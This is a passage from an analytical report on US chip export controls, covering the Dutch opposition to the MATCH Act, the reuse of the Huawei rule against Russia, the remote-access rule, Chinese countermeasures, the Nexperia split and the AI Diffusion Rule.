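A ban on servicing could do more immediate damage than a ban on sales, because it would affect machines already in China. It could also put ASML in breach of its contracts. Dutch members of parliament asked about this risk, and trade minister Sjoerdsma (2026) replied in June that companies might need licences to maintain machines they had already delivered. The minister said the government shares its partners' security concerns and prefers a "surgical" approach. EU law requires the government to judge each application on its merits,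 without singling out a country, whereas the bill calls for a policy of refusal for all of China. But the Senate text accepts other policies with "the same practical effect". The Netherlands could therefore satisfy Washington by keeping a neutral rule and refusing nearly every Chinese application, though this would make case-by-case review a formality.

ASML has a lot of revenue to lose in China. Digital Pakistan puts its revenue from the country at about €27 billion over three years, or between 26% and 36% of total revenue in each year. A parliamentary question to the Dutch government gave a share of 33% for 2025, while IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) gives about a fifth. The bill would not end all of these sales, since they include older machines.

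China could also punish companies that comply. Sjoerdsma described a Chinese decree that allows countermeasures against foreign organisations that help carry out another country's extraterritorial laws. China had recently stopped chip exports during a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Dutch city of Nijmegen.

### The Dutch campaign against the bill

Under pressure from allies and American companies, House lawmakers removed several restrictions from their version in April but kept the countrywide limit on immersion machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. American Compass, an advocacy group that supports the bill, reports that senators later included a stronger version in their proposed changes to the annual defence bill.

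In June, Sjoerdsma took the Dutch objections to Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, 2026). In November, the Dutch government concentrated on getting the measure out of the defence bill, and Sjoerdsma said its inclusion there had made it much more likely to be adopted (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen repeated the Dutch opposition during a visit to Beijing (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+.

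Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would "not simply be told what to do" and would ask Washington not to enforce the act if it passed. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) calls this a sharp turn for a country that criticised American restrictions in 2023 but adopted its own that year. The Dutch government may still give way, but it would be more likely than before to defy Washington openly.

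The request not to enforce the act could succeed, because the Senate text leaves the administration some discretion. Commerce does not have to impose controls until officials certify that talks have failed and that further delay would materially harm American security. To avoid a quarrel, the administration could also accept weaker Dutch rules as having the same practical effect. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as a transfer of power from the executive to Congress. Allies could no longer settle the matter with BIS alone, and a president could not easily trade the controls away in talks with Beijing.

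### Chip measures in the defence bill

The MATCH Act is one of three chip measures in the defence bill for 2027. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries, with oversight similar to that for arms sales, according to Lawfare. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips to make smuggling harder. These two mostly concern finished chips rather than the machines that make them.

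The measures gained support after the Megaspeed scandal. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to pass. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers warships, water projects and forests, so members who dislike the chip measures would have to vote against the whole bill to reject them.

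Some doubt remained until the last few days. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed on, which included all three measures. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on it the same week. The Senate and the president would still have to approve it.

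Shepardson and Freifeld cite Chris McGuire, the former White House official, who said negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that the final text would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips. BIS already requires such licences under its November 2026 rule. It could repeal that rule by itself, but only Congress could remove a requirement in law.

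Sjoerdsma cut short an official visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington that week (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten is due to join the talks a week later, possibly after the House has voted. Kenneth Manusama, a Dutch specialist on the United States, told EenVandaag that Congress is free to pass such a law, but that its success depends on whether the Netherlands gives in to the threat (*Ministers én premier Rob Jetten naar Amerika om 'ASML-wet' tegen te houden*, 2026).

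## How an early restriction makes later ones easier

BIS cut Russia off from foreign-made chips on 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion of Ukraine, with a rule modelled on the one for Huawei. TSMC suspended its sales to Russia within days. Huawei had been on the Entity List for a year before the first rule that covered TSMC. Russia is therefore a useful test of whether one cutoff makes the next one easier, although a war also gives governments other reasons to act.

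Political scientists use two terms, path dependence and policy feedback, to describe how one policy influences the next. Path dependence means that early choices make it easier to continue in the same direction than to change course. Paul Pierson, who applied economists' work on the idea to politics in 2000, listed four causes: one-time set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of doing what others do, and the expectation that the current course will last. Policy feedback means that a policy changes the politics that shape later ones. It can give people new resources and interests, or change how they see the problem.

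Either term applies only if the earlier restriction made the later one easier, quicker or more acceptable. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) predicts that existing AI controls will create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. This is a claim about policy feedback. The paper does not test the prediction, but the chip controls offer some evidence.

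### A legal text that can be copied

The Huawei version of the foreign direct product rule covers an item that will go into any part, component or equipment "produced, purchased, or ordered by" a Huawei company, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Could Be Imposed on Russia over Ukraine Crisis* explains. BIS used almost the same sentence in *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), but replaced Huawei with Russian military organisations, initially 49, that carry a new footnote 3 on the Entity List.

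BIS made the Russian military rule stricter than the Huawei rule it was copied from. The Huawei rule lists 16 kinds of US technology and software, while the Russian military rule covers every kind on the US control list. BIS also replaced the presumption of denial with a policy of denial. A second new rule covered Russia as a whole but left out the least sensitive goods.

The country-wide version also covers goods that pass through several factories. If a Taiwanese foundry sends wafers to Malaysia for packaging and knows that the finished chips will go to Russia, it needs a licence for the shipment to Malaysia. BIS had already dealt with this problem in the Huawei rule, which covered unfinished wafers.

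BIS had reorganized the older texts three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* (2022) reports that BIS gave names to four product rules that had been scattered across the regulations. BIS also widened the Huawei rule by dropping the words "U.S.-origin", but about three weeks later it used the Russia rule to restore them, calling the omission unintentional.

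The Russia rule's docket number contains the date 15 February, which suggests that a draft was in circulation at least nine days before the invasion. Reuters had first reported in December 2021 that officials might adapt the Huawei rule for Russia (*The US export rule that hammered Huawei teed up to hit Russia*, 2022). Officials could also point out that TSMC had obeyed the Huawei version for 17 months and that Huawei's revenue had fallen by almost 30%. An untried rule would have been a less convincing threat before the invasion, though the threat did not deter Russia.

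### Officials who had done it before

Kendler (2022), in *Keynote Remarks Of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, describes how BIS prepared its partners. The United States and the European Union set up a working group on export controls in September 2021. European companies told the group that the reach of US rules discouraged them from working with American partners. When BIS wrote the Russia rule, it therefore exempted countries that adopted similar controls.

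Kendler and Matthew Borman, a deputy, spoke to at least one foreign counterpart every day in the weeks after the invasion. Borman had held the same post during the Huawei cutoff. This continuity probably helped, but the working group was new and unrelated to Huawei, so only part of the officials' preparation came from the earlier restriction.

Experience also does not give an agency more staff, so it can copy a rule in weeks and then struggle for years to process the licence applications. BIS expected the country-wide product rule to bring in 2,000 extra applications a year, and two other parts of the package to bring in another 425.

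The November 2026 rule casts some doubt on the importance of BIS's experience. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. If so, people outside the agency could build on BIS's definitions and product codes without having administered them. A well-developed text may therefore matter more than the officials who wrote it, though BIS staff may have done more of the work than they were credited for.

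### Foundries that know how to stop an order

Two of Russia's best-known chip designers, MCST and Baikal Electronics, had no domestic factory that could replace TSMC. MCST designs the Elbrus processors used by Russia's military and intelligence services. Data Center Dynamics' *Intel and AMD halt chip sales to Russia* reported that TSMC had begun telling Russian companies it would not make their chips, and that Mikron, a Russian manufacturer, could make chips only at 65 nm or larger.

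A month before Russia invaded Ukraine, TSMC told the Washington Post that it had a "rigorous export control system" (republished by Stars and Stripes, 2022). After the US rule took effect, TSMC stopped selling to Russia and to companies known to supply Russia while it studied the rule, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC, Intel, AMD halt shipments to Russia as part of US sanctions*. TSMC needed customer records to identify those suppliers, and it had good reason to improve them after losing Huawei as a customer.

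The speed of the halt is weaker evidence. TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders within three days in May 2020, so it had little room to get faster. A foundry can also stop all orders at once without the elaborate system it needs to decide which ones it can safely resume.

Losing Russia's business also cost TSMC little. Russia accounted for less than 0.1% of the world's chip purchases, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, whereas Huawei had provided 10–15% of TSMC's business. The Russian case shows that TSMC could carry out a cutoff quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether TSMC would accept a costly one more readily the second time.

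Penalties give companies a reason to keep their compliance systems working. In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and car software without the required licences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The shipments, worth about $72 million, ran from September 2020 to September 2024. A large company could evidently overlook or misread the Huawei rule for four years, so businesses had not adjusted to it as thoroughly as TSMC's behaviour suggests.

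### Allies who join once and may join again

BIS exempted 32 countries from the Russian product rules on the first day: the 27 members of the European Union, plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. The coalition had 33 members besides the United States by the end of March and 37 by July. Kendler estimated that the United States supplied only about 5% of Russia's imports, while the coalition as a whole supplied roughly half.

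The coalition mattered less for advanced chips. Neither Taiwan nor South Korea was on the first list of exempt countries, so the US rule applied directly to TSMC and Samsung. Taiwan introduced its own formal limits on chip exports to Russia in June, according to the Carnegie Endowment. By then, Russian designers had been without TSMC for more than three months. Taiwan's limits covered chips that ran faster than 25 megahertz or had more than 144 pins, which includes almost every modern processor.

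In July 2022, Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, told senators that the coalition's work on Russia offered a "great opportunity" for more coordination, including on China (Estevez, 2022, *Statement of Alan F. Estevez*). Three months later, the United States imposed its controls on advanced chips for China, and no ally adopted matching rules at the same time. Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023, but they restricted only chipmaking machines.

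The allies had cooperated against Russia mainly because it had invaded a European country. Most of them did not see China the same way, so they cooperated less readily against it. BIS did carry over the exemption from the Russia controls, offering a similar one to about 30 countries in its December 2024 rule on chipmaking machines.

### Loopholes and repairs

Once a government has announced that a company must not get certain chips, any remaining way to get them looks like a failure of the policy. Officials who want to close that gap can cite the purpose their predecessors already defended. The August 2020 rule on Huawei, the 2023 chip thresholds and the foundry presumption were all meant to close such gaps.

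Companies that obey a restriction also gain an interest in extending it to others. Axelrod (2023), then BIS's head of enforcement, told Congress that Seagate had kept selling disk drives to Huawei after its only two competitors stopped. Those competitors were losing sales because they followed the rule. BIS had already cited this kind of unfairness when it widened the Huawei rule in August 2020. This is policy feedback in Pierson's sense, because the first rule created a group of companies that would benefit from a stricter one.

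A change presented as a repair can greatly expand a restriction. In August 2020, BIS extended its restriction to chips from every designer in the world, though it described the change as closing a gap. Governments also leave some things out of a restriction on purpose, to protect trade or keep allies' support. They may later call the same omission a loophole, which makes a new decision look like the completion of an old one.

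### Time from proposal to effect

If precedent saves work, later restrictions should generally take less time. The record is mixed:

| Restriction | From first public sign to effect | Earlier text reused | Allied participation at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's own chip designs, May 2020 | About 5½ months, from press reports in November 2019 | The older product rule's structure | No matching rules |
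| All chips for Huawei, August 2020 | 3 months, from the May rule | Most of the May text | No matching rules |
| Russia, February 2022 | About 2 months, from a Reuters report in December 2021 | Huawei wording on products and buyers | 32 exempt countries |
| Advanced chips for China, October 2022 | About 5 weeks, from Nvidia's disclosure of a BIS letter in August | The product rule's structure, and footnotes for named buyers | No matching rules |
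| Chipmaking machines, December 2024 | About 5 months, from press reports in July | The same structure, with exemptions like those for Russia | More than 30 exempt countries |
| Foundry presumption, January 2025 | About 3 months, from the discovery of TSMC's die in a Huawei processor | The 2022–23 chip controls | No matching rules |
| Remote access, November 2026 | More than 10 months, from a House bill in 2025 | Chip codes and the headquarters test | No matching rules |

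The Russia rule took less than half as long as the first Huawei rule, and BIS reused much of the text. The remote-access rule had the most precedents but took the longest. The trade truce with China and the dispute between Commerce and the Treasury probably delayed it more than the drafting did. Precedent seems to shorten the technical work, but that helps only when the president and the departments already want to act.

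These times are rough because they start when a plan became public, and officials may have begun work months earlier. The table also leaves out proposals that never took effect, so it cannot show how often precedent failed to help.

### Renting chips in another country

Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS confirmed the 2023 licence requirement on advanced chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries was still in force, after companies had begun to doubt it. But a subsidiary could still rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre.

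The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals, and BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. BIS reviews applications case by case.

The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, which is the sum of the chips' processing scores. The A100 scores 4,992, and Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800:

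A100: 12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,400 chips

H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Meta used up to 16,000 H100s to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, about 21 times the number that reaches the control's threshold. The control therefore applies to rentals far too small to train a leading model quickly. As chips get faster, fewer will be needed to reach the threshold. If scores double every 1.43 years, the doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, about 180 chips three years newer than the H100 would reach it.

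Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. For example, an operator in Malaysia might rent 400 H100s at each of two sites to a Chinese company. Each site provides 6.3 million points, which is below the threshold. If the sites share work over a network as a single system, their total of 12.6 million exceeds the threshold and the control applies.

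The licence requirement also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already owns. A data centre that bought its chips for Malaysian customers needs a licence before it provides more than the threshold to Chinese customers, even if it played no part in the original export. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, because it does not consider them a comparable security threat.

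Covering rented chips is arguably a logical extension, because a Chinese company can train the same model on them as on chips it owns. A rule that covers only ownership therefore misses much of its purpose. The headquarters test and the chip codes were also already in use.

The rule is nevertheless a larger legal step than BIS's phrase suggests. BIS advised companies in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies had followed that advice for 17 years, and BIS now treats its earlier position as a gap. The new rule avoids a complete reversal by regulating the chips according to how a data centre will use them, instead of treating the rental itself as an export. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims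 about the legality of past rentals are contestable.

BIS had first imposed a narrower restriction. Under its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), when sellers sought a licence for certain chips, one condition was that the companies receiving them in China screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Ten months later, BIS made remote access itself a reason for requiring a licence.

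### From chips to AI models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, ordering the American developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate them from other users, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

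*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) says that officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The order resembles the letter that stopped TSMC from shipping some AI chips to China in November 2024. In both cases the department imposed a licence requirement on one company without first publishing a general rule. But the department did not need the foreign direct product rule to control an American company's software, and the order covered allies as well as rivals. The chip controls probably made it seem more normal to require an export licence for AI, though no public evidence shows that officials relied on those controls.

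The episode did not lead to a permanent control on models either. The November 2026 rule deleted the product code that the withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June order still changed other governments' expectations, because it showed that the United States could cut off access within days. A later order would surprise those governments less, but they might also be better prepared to do without American models.

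### Foundries in international AI agreements

Some researchers want to use control over chip production to enforce international agreements on AI. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built on existing export controls. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of powerful AI. The plan starts with a registry and a unique identifier for each chip, then adds random audits and security features on the chips. Foundries already check their customers and report some orders to BIS, so some of the information the registry would need already exists.

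Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) go further in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, and one of their plans is a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. Inspectors could check that a factory makes only authorised designs or stays below a production limit. Satellite images and electricity use could confirm that a factory had shut down. The paper rates shutdown checks as technically ready but says factory inspections still need significant work.

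These plans could reuse the records and product definitions, but much less of the legal power. A moratorium would have to cover SMIC, which already operates under US restrictions and has little reason to obey more of them. China would have to order its own factories to stop and let others verify that they had. Because of the export controls, foundries have practice refusing customers at one government's request, but accepting inspectors who act for rival governments would be a much bigger step.

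### Did a growing threat cause both?

Early and later restrictions could also have a common cause, without the early ones leading to the later ones. If the US government became more worried about China, Russia and AI, it would have imposed more controls each year even without any precedent.

Good evidence supports this explanation. *Kevin Wolf's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* describes the controls since 2022 as a response to strategic threats from particular countries, whereas older controls mostly dealt with particular goods regardless of country. BIS justifies the remote-access rule by the danger of AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, which seemed much less pressing in 2020. The European Union adopted broad export restrictions on Russia on 25 February 2022, one day after the United States, though it had never written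 a rule like the one for Huawei.

Trade figures also show that the war reduced exports to Russia even from countries without controls. Estevez cites a Peterson Institute for International Economics analysis that found exports to Russia fell by 60% from countries with controls and by 40% from countries without them. Banking sanctions, disrupted transport and companies' fear of being associated with Russia probably caused much of the second group's decline. World chip exports to Russia from March to May were 74% lower in value than a year earlier, but that drop also reflects causes other than the controls.

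The growing threat from Russia is a better explanation for why the United States restricted it than for how. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States restricted sales to some Russian organisations and industries, but did not write a special product rule for foreign-made chips. TSMC was still making Elbrus processors in early 2022. The 2022 invasion was a far greater shock than the annexation, so some of the difference would have appeared even without the Huawei precedent. But the threat alone does not easily explain why the Russia rule copied the Huawei text so closely. The EU responded to the same invasion by restricting exports from its own territory, without claiming authority over factories in Taiwan.

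The United States has also loosened its restrictions. In January 2026, BIS moved some chip sales to China from a policy of denial to case-by-case review, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). AI had not become less powerful, so the perceived threat cannot be the only influence on policy. BIS kept the licence requirement, however, so it could return to refusing licences without writing a new control. Path dependence would predict this, but a government that wanted something to bargain with in trade talks would also have kept the requirement.

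Better evidence would come from comparing decisions in which the threat was similar but the precedents differed. If officials considered two technologies equally dangerous but restricted the one with a ready-made rule much sooner, precedent would be the better explanation, whereas equal speed would favor the common cause. A lasting improvement in relations with China would offer another test, because controls that depend only on the threat should then disappear, while path-dependent ones should remain. Internal drafts could settle some cases sooner, since they would show which texts officials started from and which alternatives they rejected as too slow.

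## How an early restriction makes later ones harder

In late May 2025, BIS told Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens that they needed licences to sell chip design software to China. Designers can hardly prepare an advanced chip for any foundry without such software. BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July under a deal in which China promised to speed up exports of rare-earth magnets. BIS had needed only a letter to each company to impose the restriction, but keeping it was harder because years of American controls and tariffs had given China reason to prepare a response.

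### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China's 2023 controls on gallium and germanium required a licence for exports to any country. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued its rules on chipmaking machines, China's commerce ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It also threatened legal action against anyone abroad who passed Chinese supplies to American buyers. Radar and power electronics use gallium, while fibre optics and infrared imaging use germanium, according to International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026). China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

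The ban probably cost the United States little. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. Reuters found that American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped in the months after the ban, which suggests that Chinese supplies were arriving through other countries. Chinese exporters lost their direct American customers, and BIS did not relax its chip controls.

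Rare earths gave China much more leverage. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. By May, its magnet exports had fallen by about three quarters from a year earlier, and Ford had shut a Chicago factory for a week. The pressure contributed to the deal on design software and helped Nvidia regain permission to sell China the H20, a slower processor designed for that market. BIS had blocked those sales in April. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said of the H20 in July, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets."

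Carmakers held small stocks of magnets and had no other supplier large enough to replace China, so the shortage hurt them within weeks. But China also encouraged a competitor. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. In June 2026, after the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to its list of companies with alleged military ties, China barred 10 American companies, including rare-earth producers, from receiving Chinese goods with military uses, according to *China Strikes Back at U.S. Sanctions With New Export Ban* (2026).

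### China's rule on foreign-made goods

China's October 2025 rule on foreign-made goods was far stricter than the American content test. A $10,000 server would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained $10 worth of the listed rare earths, but it comes under US rules only if it contains more than $2,500 worth of controlled American parts.

China also borrowed from American chip controls when it wrote the rule. It would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, almost the same threshold as in US rules. It would generally have refused buyers at least half owned by companies on its own control lists, an ownership test BIS had introduced ten days earlier. TSMC and Samsung rely on machines that contain rare-earth magnets, so China and the US would both have had some control over the same factories.

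Enforcement would have been difficult, since few manufacturers can trace rare earths to a tenth of a percent of a product's value. But China could have cut off companies that disobeyed, much as BIS can. The day after China announced the rule, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Companies bore little direct cost because China suspended the rule before the part on foreign-made goods took effect.

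Chinese law lets Beijing choose a response of almost any size and withdraw it as part of a deal. Under the 2020 Export Control Law, the commerce ministry can restrict a product with a short announcement and suspend the restriction with another. A 2021 law against foreign sanctions lets the government put individual organisations on a countermeasure list. In August 2026, China listed several American companies by ministerial order, and used announcements to tighten controls on drone exports and open an investigation into imported printers and copiers, according to 新华网's *商务部新闻发言人就对美国联邦通信委员会、美国土安全部系列涉华消极措施实施反制答记者问* (2026).

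### The split at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips that cost a few cents each, and a car may contain hundreds of them. BIS listed its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions on a listed company to any business in which it owned at least a half share, including Nexperia.

The next day, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to gain the power to block the company's decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. The government said it feared that Nexperia would move technology and production to China. Court records show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to get an exemption. The government denied acting under American pressure, but the warning gave it another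 reason to act.

On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from its packaging plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Honda stopped production in Mexico for lack of chips. China allowed exports for civilian use again in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order later that month.

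The company remained divided. Its Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so the Chinese unit looked for other suppliers and has since restarted the plant. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is suing its owner, Wingtech, and three other defendants for $2 billion over what it calls a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the allegations and is pursuing a claim of about €1 billion in Guangdong, according to EconoTimes' *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (2026).

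Wingtech's shares fell more than 70% between the start of 2026 and mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. That month, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech is appealing and says the order has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that court-appointed officials are looking for investors in Nexperia, though Nexperia's interim chief executive said in November that the company's two halves could still reunite.

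The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule six weeks after introducing it, but Nexperia was still split a year later. An ally deciding whether to act on the next American restriction now has to consider that the United States may withdraw it after the ally has suffered lasting damage.

### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

Before the Affiliates Rule, a listing generally did not cover a company's subsidiaries unless BIS named them, so a listed company could buy through one that BIS had missed. The rule added up the shares of all listed owners. If one listed company owned 30% of a business and another owned 25%, their combined 55% would bring the business under the rule. A subsidiary would also inherit a footnote on its parent's listing, so a foundry might need a licence to make chips for a company that was not on any list.

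The rule would have extended US restrictions to thousands of Chinese companies at once. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, expected it to reduce revenue by $600 million in the company's 2026 financial year, about 2% of its annual sales. China's commerce ministry condemned the rule and, ten days after the rule took effect, announced its own controls.

Trump and Xi settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. After the leaders met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments extended their tariff truce by two months, according to China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026). They later extended these suspensions too:

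| Suspended measure | Announced or issued | Suspension runs until |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's additional rare-earth controls | October 2025 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | 27 January 2027 |

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no reason for the extension and does not mention China. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes the extension as part of the truce, which is the obvious explanation. BIS has kept the text of the rule, which will come back into force in January if BIS does nothing.

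The suspension has not stopped the United States from imposing other restrictions. BIS filed the extension on 5 November and announced the November 2026 rule ten days later. That rule restricts much of the advanced foundry business that the Affiliates Rule would, because it applies to any designer with a Chinese parent, listed or not. The Affiliates Rule would matter more for machines and spare parts, which a listed Chinese foundry might buy through an unlisted subsidiary. The United States suspended it in exchange for minerals, leaving that route partly open.

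### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, while arms-embargoed countries could buy almost none. Most other countries were generally limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 processors each through 2027, though approved companies could buy more. This middle group included 17 of the 27 European Union members, among them Poland and Portugal.

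The rule also controlled some AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Its supporters wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries and to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States or allied countries. But it also restricted sales to friendly countries. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia and other companies opposed it. Several governments objected to their place in the middle group.

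On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS said it would not enforce it. The law firm O'Melveny reports that BIS was responding to industry concerns that the rule would suppress innovation and limit access to foreign markets. BIS also thought the rule was harming American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.

BIS overreached again the same day with guidance stating that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. It argued that the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology without the necessary licence. After China protested, BIS dropped the words "anywhere in the world" from its announcement, but the legal risk for users remained.

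BIS promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule but took 18 months to formally withdraw most of it. Morrison Foerster explains that this left companies unsure whether BIS's older guidance still applied. The November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, but added licence requirements for only five more countries. It also exempted many sales to American-owned data centres in those countries. The failure of the broad rule therefore left BIS with a narrower restriction that fewer governments and American companies had reason to oppose.

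### The H200 and its claim on foundry capacity

BIS reversed another policy in January 2026, when it stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to consider applications case by case. The new policy covers chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the score of 4,800 at which chips need a licence. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, so the new policy excludes it.

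The conditions show what worried American officials. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Sales of each product to China, measured by total processing performance, cannot exceed half of its sales in the United States. The exporter must also certify that making the chips will not take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

The condition on foundry capacity could be very restrictive. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. About 60 of these large dies fit on a wafer, so the rest would need at least:

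1,300,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 22,000 wafers

That figure ignores defective dies. TSMC makes the H200 with the same family of 4 nm processes as Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If its production lines are full, most of those wafers would displace other orders, and Nvidia could meet the condition only by using stock or spare capacity. BIS can instead interpret the condition loosely, but then American customers may have to wait.

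The January rule makes it easier for Chinese companies to apply for Nvidia's chips, while the November rule makes it harder for them to have their own chips made at TSMC. A government could defend this combination if it wanted China to remain dependent on American designers, but it would have more trouble if it mainly wanted to limit China's computing power, because the H200 is much faster than most chips Chinese designers can order from foreign foundries.

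The reversal also gave Nvidia and the US government a financial interest in Chinese sales, which may lead them to oppose a later restriction. Nvidia gained a chance to recover those sales, and the US government arranged to take 25% of their value through a tariff on chips passing through the United States. Chinese customs officials, however, told companies in January that H200s could not enter the country, before the Chinese government reportedly approved a first batch later that month. It may want enough foreign chips to train AI models without losing the demand that supports Huawei.

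### Replacing American technology

A foreign company can also try to escape US controls by removing American parts or equipment from its products. For example, in 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the same strict controls as weapons. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded with satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them.

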